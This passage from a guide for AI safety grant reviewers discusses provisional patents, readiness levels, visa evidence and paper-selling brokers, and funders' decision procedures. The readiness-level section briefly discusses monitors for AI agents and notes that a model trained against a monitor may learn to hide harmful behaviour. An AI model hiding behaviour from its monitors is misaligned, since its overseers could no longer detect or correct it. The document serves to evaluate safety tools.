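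The audit will miss some real influence. Google asks that websites included in Google Scholar consist mainly of scholarly articles, so Scholar probably misses many references in forum posts, where AI safety researchers do much of their arguing. A reviewer can ask the applicant for two or three examples of other people using or criticizing the work, wherever they appeared. A detailed forum post by someone who ran the applicant's code and found a bug would be worth reading, even if no citation database counts it.

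## Provisional patents and self-assessed readiness levels

Applicants can obtain two common markers of credibility without anyone else evaluating the work. Filing a provisional patent application costs as little as $65, and a technology readiness level is free because applicants can assign it themselves.

### From filing to grant

Section 111(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* requires a provisional application to include a written description of the invention and any drawings needed to understand it. It does not require claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent would stop other people from doing, and it exempts provisional applications from examination. According to the US patent office's guide *Provisional Application for Patent*, the inventor needs no oath and should not submit a list of earlier work, since no examiner will read it.

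The description in a provisional application is supposed to be full enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. A poor description usually causes trouble only later, when someone asks whether it supports the claims in a full application. Crouch (2012), who writes the patent law blog Patently-O, found that in a small sample of provisional applications, about 35% had no claims and about 15% were essentially presentation materials.

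A provisional application lapses after 12 months. To keep its filing date, the inventor must file a full, "non-provisional" application within that time or ask the patent office to convert the provisional one. An inventor who misses the deadline unintentionally has two more months to file the full application and petition the office to restore the date.

An examiner then decides whether the full application's claims are new, useful and non-obvious. The average wait for a first response was 20.5 months in January 2025, according to the USPTO's financial report for that year. In *What is a Patent Worth?*, Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2017) found that startups' first applications took an average of 3.2 years to receive a final decision. An honest applicant with a strong invention may therefore have only a pending application for years.

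### What "patent pending" means

An inventor may use the words "patent pending" as soon as the provisional application is on file. The phrase means only that an application exists and is still active, not that anyone has assessed it.

Section 292 of the same title of the U.S. Code prohibits putting "patent pending" on a product or in its advertising to deceive the public when no application is pending. The fine is at most $500 per offence, and only the federal government can sue for it, though a business that suffers a competitive injury can sue for damages. The section concerns products and advertising, so it may not cover the same words in a grant application.

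An inventor can also truthfully write "patent pending" for a long time without any examination of the application. A practitioner commenting on Crouch's 2012 post described refiling the same provisional application when its year runs out, provided that nobody has disclosed the invention. The inventor loses the earlier filing date by doing this.

Some applicants write that they hold a "provisional patent". According to the Oppedahl blog on patent practice, no such thing exists, because a provisional application can never become a patent without a further step by the inventor. The blog's complaint was about the patent office itself, whose new website had invited visitors to "File a provisional patent", so a reviewer should correct the phrase without assuming dishonesty. The USPTO also warns about promotion firms that have taken inventors' money and left them with no patent.

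### How many applications survive

The table shows fees and outcomes at each stage of a patent application for the three classes of applicant that pay different fees. Small entities include independent inventors, non-profits and businesses with fewer than 500 employees. Micro entities must also meet limits on income and earlier filings, and many independent researchers probably qualify. The fees come from the eCFR's *National application filing, search, and examination fees*, were in force in July 2026, and exclude lawyers' fees, extra claims and later charges. The share of provisional applications that lapse comes from Crouch (2021), and the share of full applications that succeed comes from Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026). The last row multiplies the share of provisional applications that don't lapse by the share of full applications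 that succeed.

| | Large entity | Small entity | Micro entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a provisional application | $325 | $130 | $65 |
| Filing, search and examination fees for a full application | $2,000 | $730 (filed online) | $400 |
| Provisional applications that lapse | 25% | 44% | 78% |
| Full applications that became patents, of those resolved in January 2026 | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Rough share of provisional applications that lead to a patent | 60% | 34% | 9% |

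The last row is only a rough guide because the two rates come from different years, the second covers all published applications, including those that didn't begin as provisional ones, and inventors sometimes combine several provisional applications into one full application. Even so, a provisional application from a micro entity probably has about a one in ten chance of leading to a patent. Much of the difference between the columns may reflect money and legal help. Large companies can pay a lawyer to argue with the examiner for years, while an independent researcher may let a good provisional application lapse because a full one costs too much.

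Lapsed provisional applications stay secret, so a reviewer has to ask the applicant for a copy. Crouch estimated in 2021 that 1.4 million of them had been lost to the public, and wrote that nobody could tell whether they contained anything valuable.

An LLM can now write the description for a provisional application, a task that used to take some effort. In Australia, where provisional applications also last 12 months and are not examined, filings rose from 4,343 in 2024 to 6,867 in 2025, according to IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026). The share of applicants filing without a patent attorney rose from 27% to 52%, and 63% had never applied for a patent before. IP Australia says the pattern is consistent with AI tools making drafting cheaper.

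The patent attorney Mark Summerfield goes further in Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), calling generative AI the only plausible explanation for the jump. One person had filed 48 provisional applications in ten months. The most prolific individuals tended to file on many unrelated subjects, often including AI, quantum technology and digital security. In 2017, well before these tools, Summerfield had found that more than 90% of self-filed provisional applications in Australia went no further, and expects AI drafting to change little. Summerfield's profession competes with AI drafting, which could bias these opinions, but the filing counts don't depend on them.

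A provisional application takes a $65 fee and an afternoon with an LLM, so a weak candidate can file one about as easily as a strong one. Under Spence's signaling model, it should therefore be poor evidence of quality, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers who want to keep the option of a patent abroad still have a good reason to file before posting a preprint. US law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply, but in many other countries publication can destroy the right to a patent.

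### What a granted patent shows

A grant is better evidence than a filing, because an examiner has compared the claims with earlier work. But the patent office is less selective than many people assume. Crouch (2026) grouped resolved applications by filing date and calculated the share that became patents. The rate fell from 71% for applications filed in 2001 to 59% for those filed in May 2006, then rose to 82% for those filed in early 2020. *The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026) groups them by month of decision instead, which gives a more current rate of 75%. Changes in what people filed may explain some of the swing, but patents from different decades did not necessarily pass the same test.

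Whether a patent is granted also depends on who examines the application. The USPTO assigns applications within a technical field to examiners more or less at random. Farre-Mensa and colleagues found that the median examiner granted 61.5% of applications, and that getting an examiner at the 75th percentile of leniency instead of the 25th raised an applicant's chance of a patent by 11.8 percentage points.

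Examiners are also under pressure to work faster. *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a backlog of about 756,000 applications. The patent office now requires examiners to review more applications and gives them less training, which examiners and others told the GAO could lower the quality of examination. Software inventions face an extra legal hurdle because abstract ideas can't be patented, but examiners are instructed to favour the applicant in borderline cases. Under guidance quoted in JD Supra's *Strategic Prosecution in 2026*, they should reject a "close call" on eligibility only if the claim is more likely than not to be ineligible.

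Suppose a researcher patents a method for detecting deception in AI models by training a classifier on their internal activity. The examiner has searched for earlier descriptions of the method and concluded that it would not have been obvious to a specialist. This helps a reviewer judge whether the idea is new, but the examiner has not run the classifier. Patent law requires an invention to be useful, but that requirement is easy to meet, and a detector that misses most deceptive answers could still meet it. Critics of the patent office like to cite US Patent 6,293,874, for a buttock-kicking apparatus, which Farre-Mensa and colleagues include in a list of patents on worthless inventions.

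### Why investors respond to patents

Venture capitalists treat patents as a signal, and applicants sometimes point to this. *Patents as Signals for Startup Financing* presents a version of Spence's model in which founders file for patents partly to show investors the quality of their inventions, and finds that the model fits data on Israeli startups from 1994 to 2011. A study published by the European Patent Office (EPO) and the EU's trade mark office, described in the EPO's *New study reveals how IP helps startups raise finance*, found that startups that filed early for patents or trade marks were more likely to raise venture capital later. Both offices have an interest in that conclusion, and better startups may simply file more.

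*How patenting informs VC investors* (Haeussler, Harhoff and Mueller, 2014) followed 190 British and German biotechnology companies seeking venture capital. Companies that had filed patent applications were more likely to get funding. As the patent office examined the applications, investors became more likely to fund a company after favourable information and less likely after unfavourable information.

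These results concern something much more demanding than a US provisional application. Haeussler and colleagues chose European filings partly because they cost more than US ones and have no provisional stage, so a company commits itself when it files. They argue that the cost and effort of meeting the patent criteria fall as the quality of the technology rises, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal. A US provisional application does not meet this condition, because it costs $65 to file and nobody examines it. Researchers also can't easily study provisional applications on their own, because those that lapse remain secret.

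Farre-Mensa and colleagues separated the effect of a granted patent from the effect of the invention's quality. They studied all 34,215 first patent applications that US startups had filed since 2001 and that received a decision by the end of 2013. Because chance decided which startups got a lenient examiner, the researchers could compare startups that had equally good inventions on average but differed in whether they won a patent. Winning a first patent raised a startup's chance of getting venture capital over the next three years by 47%. A second or third patent had no clear effect on venture funding.

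This is strong evidence that patents attract money, but rather weak evidence that investors are right to treat them as a mark of quality. The extra funding went to startups that were lucky in which examiner they were assigned. Funding them may still have been sensible, since a patent lets a company keep competitors out and lenders accept it as collateral. A funder of AI safety research usually wants other people to adopt a successful method, so the right to exclude them has little value to the funder and could even be a drawback. The funder might ask whether the applicant plans to license the method freely.

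A reviewer who wants to follow up a patent claim can ask for four things:

- the application number and filing date, which show whether a provisional application has passed its 12 months;
- whether the application is provisional, non-provisional or granted;
- the text as filed, of which the USPTO can supply a certified copy to the applicant;
- any letters from the examiner.

The examiner's letters are the most useful. The first assesses the application in detail, and a list of closely related earlier work can save a reviewer hours of searching. Reviewers can make the same request for patents offered as evidence for an EB-1A or O-1A visa.

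### Technology readiness levels

NASA engineers needed a common way to say how far a new technology was from being safe to fly. NASA researcher Stan Sadin proposed a scale in 1974. The agency later used seven levels, and a 1995 white paper by John Mankins described the nine in use today. The middle column of the table has shortened versions of NASA's definitions, and the last column gives a possible equivalent of each level for a tool that monitors AI agents for harmful behaviour.

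| Level | NASA's definition, shortened | A monitoring tool for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Someone reports that a model's internal activity changes when it deceives |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | A proposal to raise an alert when that change appears |
| 3 | Critical function shown in a proof of concept | A classifier separates honest from deceptive answers in one small model |
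| 4 | Components validated in a laboratory | The classifier and alert software work together on a test set |
| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | They work on realistic records of agents' actions |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | The whole tool runs on a copy of a company's agent system |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the operational environment | The whole tool watches real agents doing real work |
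| 8 | Final system completed and qualified by testing | The finished version passes the company's tests for release |
| 9 | Final system proven in operation | The finished version has a record of successful use |

In 1999 the GAO recommended the scale to the US Defense Department, which adopted it in the early 2000s to judge whether technology was mature enough to build into weapons. The European Union added it to its Horizon 2020 research programme in 2014, and many EU funding calls now state the level a project should start from or reach. This gives applicants a reason to pick the level that fits the call.

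NASA and the Pentagon check the readiness level a developer claims. The GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes how an independent assessment should work. A team of experts from outside the project first identifies the critical technologies, meaning those that are new or used in a new way and that the system needs in order to work. The team then compares the test evidence for each one with the definition of its claimed level, and writes a report explaining its ratings. In a monitoring tool, the classifier would be critical but the dashboard would not, so a polished dashboard couldn't raise the rating of a classifier that had been evaluated only on a test set.

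Even experienced engineers find the readiness scale hard to apply consistently. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) interviewed and surveyed people who use it at work, who named subjectivity among its problems. A rating depends heavily on what counts as a "relevant" environment. The study did not measure how far self-ratings exceed independent ones, so it gives reviewers no standard correction, such as subtracting two levels.

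Machine learning needs some changes to the scale, because a model's behaviour depends on data that may shift after release. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes ten levels, from 0 to 9, with a review before a project moves up. A short document called a TRL card records the project's tests and known weaknesses. Projects can move back down, for example when a review uncovers a problem with the data. Level 7 on this scale covers integrating the model with existing production systems, which differs from NASA's level 7, so a reviewer should first ask which scale the author used.

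### A monitoring tool at "TRL 7"

Suppose an independent researcher applies for money to extend a monitoring tool for AI agents and rates it TRL 7 on NASA's scale. The Defense Department's guidance for that level calls for test results from a prototype in its operational environment, including who ran the tests, how the results compared with expectations and what problems came up. The reviewer can request the same kind of evidence in a short email asking where the tool ran, what the test record is and how often the tool failed.

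Many authors' answers to the first question will lower the rating. If the tool has only run on a public test set, it is at level 4. If it has processed stored records from a company's agents, it may be at level 5 or 6. The author may have chosen the higher rating in good faith, thinking that using a commercial AI model made the environment operational. The work may be just as good with a lower rating, and the reviewer now knows what the author has tested.

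Another author's claim to readiness level 7 might be justified. In this invented example, the tool monitored coding agents at a small software company for three weeks. It checked 20,000 sessions and raised 220 alerts, four of which staff confirmed as real problems. Staff also read 600 randomly chosen sessions without alerts and found no problems.

The rating is correct, but the failure rate is still mostly unknown. About 98% of the alerts were false. For missed problems, a useful rule is that if *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence:

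3/600 = 0.5%, and 0.5% of the 19,780 sessions without an alert is about 99.

The tool may have caught all four problems that occurred, or four out of about 103. Planting known problems would narrow that range much faster than reading more ordinary sessions. NASA's definition of level 7 sets no minimum detection rate, so a tool could reach it by running in a real company and missing nearly every problem. The readiness level describes where the author has demonstrated the tool, so the reviewer still has to ask how well it worked.

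### Where the scale fits safety research badly

NASA can describe the conditions on a Mars mission before launch and reproduce many of them in a test chamber, but some AI safety research concerns systems that nobody has built. A method for supervising models far more capable than today's can't reach level 7, because its operational environment doesn't exist yet. The best available test may use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and part of the research is finding out whether that counts as a "relevant environment". A funder who ranked proposals by readiness level would favour tools for current chatbots over this kind of work, however good it was.

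The target of a safety tool may adapt to it, unlike the radiation that a spacecraft's shielding has to block. People who want to misuse a model will look for requests that a filter misses, and a model trained to avoid setting off a monitor may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Even without such pressure, a classifier trained on one model's internal activity may fail on the next version. A level 9 rating earned in March could therefore be out of date by June, whereas a valve that has flown on ten missions is likely to work on an eleventh of the same kind.

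Some safety work has no technology readiness level (TRL) because it produces a finding, which will never go into operation. Examples include a proof that a certain kind of oversight cannot work, or an experiment showing that a popular test is unreliable. An author who gives such work a TRL has probably filled in a box on a form. For a tool, the model and version it ran on, the dates, and whether anyone was trying to defeat it would be more informative than a TRL.

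## Visa review for extraordinary ability

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides who qualifies for an EB-1A or O-1A. Its officers judge researchers in every field, mainly from documents, and federal regulations list the kinds of document that count. Because the list is public and an article or an award can help someone gain permanent residence, brokers have begun selling both.

The EB-1A appeals to independent researchers for two reasons. First, it requires neither a job offer nor a prior search for American workers, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Kazarian v. US Citizenship, et al* (2010), the leading federal appeals court decision on the category. Second, it has a shorter queue. CBS News, in *Demand for high-achiever visas fuels a pay-to-play industry*, explains that US law caps employment-based visas (at 140,000 in fiscal year 2025) and gives at most 7% to nationals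 of any one country. Indians and Chinese can therefore wait years for an EB-2, which requires only "exceptional ability". Someone who would comfortably qualify for an EB-2 has a strong reason to try for an EB-1A instead.

The O-1A is temporary. Under the regulation reproduced in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(o)*, researchers cannot petition for themselves and need a US employer or agent to file for them. Chowdhury (2026), in *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?*, attributes part of the growing interest in O-1 visas to uncertainty about the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers.

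### The published criteria

A major international award such as a Nobel Prize can meet the evidence requirement for either category. Everyone else needs at least three kinds of evidence from a list of ten for the EB-1A or eight for the O-1A. The table shortens the entries and adds markers that researchers might offer for each.

| Criterion | Category | Markers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Nationally or internationally recognized prizes for excellence | Both | Awards, including some that charge entrants a fee |
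| Membership of associations that require outstanding achievements | Both | Membership of professional societies |
| Material about the person in professional or major media | Both | News coverage, sometimes arranged by a publicity firm |
| Judging other people's work | Both | Peer review, thesis review, award panels |
| Original contributions of major significance | Both | Citations, patents, experts' letters |
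| Scholarly articles | Both | Journal and conference papers |
| Critical role for a distinguished organization | Both | Employers' letters |
| High salary | Both | Contracts, pay records |
| Display of work at artistic exhibitions | EB-1A only | Seldom relevant to research |
| Commercial success in the performing arts | EB-1A only | Not relevant to research |

None of the criteria requires the research to be correct. "Original contributions of major significance" comes closest, but an officer who cannot follow the research has to judge it by citations and letters. Petitioners can also choose which three criteria to meet, so someone who is buying evidence can pick the cheapest.

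USCIS gives officers more detailed guidance in its Policy Manual. Officers should consider a publication's intended audience and circulation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Provides New Guidance for EB-1 Eligibility Criteria*. For awards, they look at how the organizers choose winners, according to a National Law Review guide. These questions concern selectivity, so they are more useful than asking whether a certificate exists.

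### Counting and weighing evidence

Poghos Kazarian, an Armenian theoretical physicist, petitioned for an EB-1A in 2003. He listed six astrophysics articles and an e-print in an online archive at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The USCIS appeals office gave him no credit for authorship because he had not shown that anyone had cited these papers. It also refused to count his reviews of student theses as judging, because the students were at his own university.

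The Ninth Circuit ruled that the office had invented both requirements. The regulation asks for scholarly articles and does not mention citations, so uncited articles count. Citations may matter later, when the officer decides whether the petitioner is at the very top of the field. The opinion thus separates two steps:

1. Count how many kinds of qualifying evidence the petitioner has supplied.
2. If there are at least three, decide whether the whole record shows sustained acclaim and a place among the small percentage at the top of the field. This step is called the final merits determination.

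Kazarian still lost, because he had met only two criteria. In one of his letters, Kip Thorne, a Caltech physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize, compared the research to what one would expect from a young professor at a strong American research university. A grantmaker would probably treat that as an excellent reference, but the letters did not persuade officers that Kazarian had made a contribution of major significance. The court called him a promising physicist who might well have qualified for an "exceptional ability" visa. An EB-1A denial is therefore poor evidence that someone's research is not substantive.

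USCIS issued a memorandum on how to evaluate such evidence in December 2010, according to the court opinion in *ETSY, Inc. v. Jaddou*. Mehta (2018) recalls in *The Curse of Kazarian v. USCIS in Extraordinary Ability Adjudications* that lawyers had at first welcomed *Kazarian* because it meant that each piece of evidence did not have to be extraordinary. But the second step also lets an officer turn down someone who has met every formal requirement.

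USCIS denied the petition of Anahita Mukherji, an Indian journalist. It accepted that she met five criteria but found no sustained acclaim after 2015, according to Manifest Law. In January 2026 a federal judge in Nebraska overturned the denial, ruling that USCIS had adopted its two-step analysis without the public notice and comment that federal law requires, according to Legal Services Incorporated's *Federal Court Finds EB-1A Final Merits Analysis Policy Unlawful*. The ruling binds USCIS only in that case, according to Berardi Immigration Law's *Federal Court Challenges*.

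The weighing step is also the main protection against bought evidence. If officers only counted the kinds of evidence submitted, anyone who could assemble three acceptable kinds would qualify.

### What the brokers sell

CBS News found dozens of posts and advertisements on Telegram, Facebook and WhatsApp that offered authorship of scholarly papers for a fee. Several targeted visa applicants. Three of the advertisers told CBS that clients did not have to contribute to the papers.

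Abhishek Bakare, a software engineer who had built an AI tool for spotting low-quality research, posed as a customer and recorded a call with one seller. The seller offered to make him fourth author of a nearly finished computer science paper for $500. The seller claimed to have 55 clients, most of whom wanted an EB-1A or similar visa. A conference co-sponsored by IEEE later accepted a paper with the same title. The seller told CBS that the $500 was a conference fee and that he only adds people who work on a paper.

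Another broker, based in Nigeria, charged $500 for one citation, roughly a hundred times the price per citation at the mills described earlier. He promised to place it in a human-written journal article, where it may be harder to detect than a mill's bulk citations. He said all his clients wanted US visas, and visa applicants may also be willing to pay more.

Other companies offer "profile building", which can cover several criteria at once. Next League Program, an Arizona company, promised on its website that participants would have at least one book, over 100 articles and a patent to their name. Two former clients who had each paid about $10,000 said they mostly received recorded videos. CBS found that at least seven successful EB-1A petitioners from the programme held the same business award, which immigration lawyers said was easy to get for a fee. At least two had published in a journal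 whose website promised peer-reviewed publication within four hours.

Some participants also founded a professional association. The company's owner told CBS that he agreed to chair it so that its leader on paper would be a US citizen. The regulation counts membership only if the association requires outstanding achievements, but an officer has to check more than the association's name to find out whether it does.

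The company denies selling or requiring any particular award or publication, and says participants choose where to publish. Two former participants whom the owner referred to CBS praised the programme and credited it with helping them get visas.

Two former USCIS officials told CBS that the agency knew a growing number of petitioners were using bought or fraudulent credentials. One said, "If you have money, then you have a way to buy your evidence." But Melissa Warburton, an immigration lawyer who used to work at USCIS, said the vast majority of EB-1A petitioners are not fraudulent. Neither CBS nor the officials estimated the share of petitions that contain bought evidence.

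Payment alone does not show whether evidence is genuine. In *The Credibility Problem in Extraordinary Ability Cases*, Mehta and Chowdhary (2026) point out that some reputable awards charge fees and that people hire publicity firms for ordinary business reasons. They would ask whether the evidence reflects independent recognition or exists mainly to satisfy a criterion. They also see the same combinations of memberships, awards and judging invitations in many petitions, often because petitioners copied approaches they saw online that had worked for others. An honest petitioner who follows popular advice can therefore submit a file that looks like one a broker put together.

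### Filing and approval rates

USCIS received about 2,500 EB-1A petitions in the last three months of 2021 and nearly 7,500 in April to June 2025, according to CBS's analysis of agency data. Beyond Border's *EB-1A Approval Rate in 2026* reports 18,633 decisions in fiscal year 2025, an average of about 4,660 a quarter. Petitions were therefore arriving much faster than officers were deciding them.

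*USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026) compiles the approval rates below from USCIS data. The EB-2 national interest waiver exempts people from needing a job offer if their work benefits the country enough.

| Quarter | EB-1A | O-1 | EB-2 national interest waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 74.7% | 94.4% | 62.7% |
| January–March 2025 | 72.7% | 94.6% | 67.3% |
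| April–June 2025 | 66.5% | 93.8% | 54.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 53.4% | 92.7% | 35.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 47.5% | 91.0% | 42.5% |
| January–March 2026 | 41.8% | 91.2% | 48.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 32.2% | 91.0% | 55.3% |

The EB-1A approval rate more than halved while the published criteria stayed the same. Two accounts of a Washington Post investigation give possible reasons. Lawyers say officers increasingly reject people at the final merits step because they personally find them unextraordinary, according to Raw Story's *Melania's 'extraordinary ability' visa now rejecting actual geniuses under Trump* (2026). Finn Reynolds of Lawfully, an immigration data firm, attributes about half of the rise in denials to tougher scrutiny and the rest to weak, templated or AI-written petitions, with a shortage of officers making the problem worse. Neal's *Denials Explode for Melania’s ‘Einstein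 Visa’ Under Trump* (2026) notes that the Post could not establish that the administration had told officers to be stricter.

If Reynolds is right, scrutiny accounts for about 21 percentage points of the fall in the approval rate, so roughly 21 in every 100 petitions would have succeeded in late 2024 but failed in mid-2026. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether officers used to approve weak petitions or now reject strong ones.

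The O-1 rate barely moved, although the O-1A criteria are nearly the same as the EB-1A's. This may be partly because an employer or agent has to back each O-1 petition, which could screen out weak candidates. The O-1 figures also include artists and entertainers. Even so, the gap suggests the outcome depends heavily on how officers weigh evidence. USCIS has acknowledged the overlap between the two categories. An officer who denies an EB-1A to someone with O-1 status should briefly explain why, according to Erickson Immigration Group's *USCIS EB-1A Evidence Requirement Updates*.

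### How USCIS has responded

An officer who finds a gap in a petition can send a request for evidence, which gives the petitioner a chance to fill it. EY's *United States updates USCIS policy guidance that authorizes discretionary denials* (2026) reports that since 5 August 2026, officers have had explicit discretion to deny some filings without sending one, for example when required evidence is missing. This saves time on hopeless petitions, but it could hurt a researcher who has good evidence but explains it poorly.

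Immigration lawyers and former USCIS employees told CBS that the agency may be re-examining EB-1A cases it has already approved. It can revoke an approval if it proves fraud or wilful misrepresentation, and can also try to remove a person's citizenship.

Petitioners used to be able to avoid many fraud findings by withdrawing. Bloomberg Law's *USCIS Guidance Adds Consequences for Immigrant Fraud Findings* (2026) describes guidance that ended this option, based on a decision by USCIS's appeals office. The case involved an H-1B petition, but Mehta and Chowdhary argue that its reasoning extends to the EB-1 and O-1. A fraud finding can bar someone from the United States permanently, so buying a paper is now riskier. In Spence's terms, this could restore some of a paper's value as a signal, provided that officers catch enough of the buyers and wrongly accuse few honest petitioners.

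USCIS also uses software, the ELIS Evidence Classifier, to label uploaded documents and select which ones officers see first. Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026) reports that lawyers have received requests for documents they had already filed, which would be consistent with labelling errors. USCIS has published no error rates. The law firm also blames AI for rising denials but does not measure its effect. Approvals of national interest waivers rose for three quarters while EB-1A approvals fell, so a tool that affected both categories in the same way could not explain the pattern.

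Gambler (2026), in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services*, told a Senate subcommittee in February that USCIS had no antifraud strategy and had not evaluated whether its antifraud activities worked. The agency had completed fraud risk assessments for only three benefits: investor visas, asylum, and petitions by victims of domestic abuse. It had fully carried out only one of the six recommendations the GAO made in 2022 and expected to finish the main reforms by September 2026.

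Gambler also testified that a third party may file fraudulent documents without the applicant's knowledge. A false statement in a consultant's letter therefore does not by itself show that the petitioner meant to deceive.

### Qualified people whom the system fails

Long queues push people with real achievements towards paid help. Loren Locke, an immigration lawyer, told CBS that the backlog makes people more desperate and more willing to take risks. Locke sees nothing wrong with a coach who helps someone apply for legitimate opportunities, but finds it hard to tell that kind of help from shady services. Someone who has waited years may not check carefully which kind a consultant offers.

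Officers can also miss achievements that are easy to document. James Hollis, a lawyer in Memphis, described a client who was a technology entrepreneur and had raised more than $60 million, sold companies and appeared in 20 news stories. USCIS found that the client met none of the criteria, according to Raw Story. Hollis was describing his own client's case, and his account may leave out reasons the officer had.

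AI safety researchers have a harder case to make. A forum post may have changed how several laboratories test their models, but an officer who considers circulation and intended audience could reasonably take it for a blog entry. A paper in an obscure journal looks more like what the regulation describes, even if nobody reviewed it. Researchers who may want to apply for the visa therefore have a legitimate reason to seek formal publications that their colleagues would not need.

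The O-1A regulation allows "comparable evidence" when the criteria do not readily apply to an occupation. For the EB-1A, USCIS may accept a presentation at a major trade show in place of a scholarly article from someone outside academia, according to Erickson Immigration Group. An officer would still need to know which workshops and forums AI safety researchers take seriously.

### Expert endorsement in the UK

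For the UK's Global Talent visa, specialists assess researchers' ability. Researchers first need an endorsement from an expert body, such as the Royal Society for natural scientists or the Royal Academy of Engineering for engineers, unless they have won one of certain major prizes. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, then decides on the visa.

The nearest American equivalent is the written advisory opinion that must accompany an O-1A petition. The opinion can add expert knowledge, but USCIS still decides whether the person has extraordinary ability. The EB-1A has no such requirement, so officers may hear only from experts the petitioner chose.

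Expert endorsement should make it harder to succeed with a bought paper, because a specialist can read it. But belonging to an institution is still an advantage. Some researchers qualify for a quicker endorsement through an academic post, a fellowship or a grant from an approved funder, and independent researchers usually have none of these. Specialists can also disagree about good work, as the two NeurIPS committees did.

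### Lessons for grant reviewers

Publishing criteria is fair to applicants who have no friends in the field to tell them the unwritten rules. But a third party can supply most of the items on the visa lists. A funder could instead publish the questions its reviewers will ask, such as what the applicant's main claim is and what result would refute it. Applicants can prepare for those questions only by understanding the work. Funders should also avoid letting applicants choose any three markers from a list, since a long list helps whoever can buy the easiest ones.

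The O-1 regulation requires experts who write reference letters to describe the person's achievements in factual terms, state their own expertise and explain how they came to know the facts. A grantmaker could ask referees for the same. "I reran the main experiment and got a similar result" is far more useful than "this is groundbreaking work", and the grantmaker can check it with a phone call.

Some applicants now list the visa itself as a credential. Chowdhury describes an entrepreneur who publicly announced that the United States had recognized him as an "alien of extraordinary ability". USCIS probably based that decision on the same articles, awards and letters that appear elsewhere in the application, so a reviewer who also counts the visa would count them twice.

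## How AI safety funders decide, and how reliable grant review is

Unlike visa officers, AI safety grantmakers usually know the field, and no regulation specifies which documents they should count. They can read an applicant's paper, talk to the applicant or ask a colleague who has used the work. How much of this they do depends on the funder's procedure and on how many applications each person handles.

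### Where the money is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that expected to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026. The six that take general applications account for about $142 million, or 8%. These figures are rough, because some money passes through two funders and some of the other seven run open calls for particular kinds of work. Even so, an unknown researcher can compete for only a small part of the field's money, and funders mostly seek out the people who receive the rest.

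The table covers four private funders and one government programme. The private funders' figures come from the same bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Money | Size of grants | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in 2025; about $1 billion expected in 2026 | $12,000 to $160 million | Staff, with 43 people on AI-focused teams |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63 million recommended in its main 2026 round | About $550,000 on average | Two funders, advised by 12 part-time recommenders |
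| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | £27 million in its first round | Mostly £50,000 to £1 million | Expert reviewers and a board |
| Manifund | $7 million from January to October 2026 | Up to $500,000 | Individual regrantors and donors |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $4 million expected in 2026 | Usually under $150,000 | One full-time head, with part-time advisers |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026) describes three routes to a grant there. Staff respond to proposals, renew and expand earlier grants, or decide that an organization should exist and recruit someone to found it. Recruiting founders takes the most staff time per dollar, and Muehlhauser's team closed a call for proposals so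 it could recruit more of them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz. Its recommenders estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and software turns the estimates into proposed grants. Applicants to the main 2026 round waited more than five months for results. About 40 "Speculators" can approve grants faster, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had already received one of these grants, so an applicant has usually had to convince a Speculator before SFF would evaluate the application.

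Manifund also relies on individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone and often post a reason. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026, an average of about $15,000. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 to the research group Forethought because its work had opened new directions in Perez's own safety research. Perez had used the work, which is strong evidence that it is useful. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to a young group called Lyptus Research, wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced the assessment. Thomas Larsen backed a project after several trusted people recommended the team. Becker and Larsen relied partly on people they knew, and a stranger may have nobody in that circle to vouch for them.

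The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2026. EA Funds, which runs it, says the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017. The new fund aims to back people and organizations at an early stage. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to justify all the others. It has promised quarterly reports but had not made any grants public by 1 November.

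Some of the LTFF's former managers planned to continue making grants through a spin-off, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. Because these managers read the first manager's opinion before scoring, their scores may add little information.

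### A government competition

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the most formal of these procedures. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most rejections came at the first stage, which about one application in eight passed, while more than half of those shortlisted won a grant.

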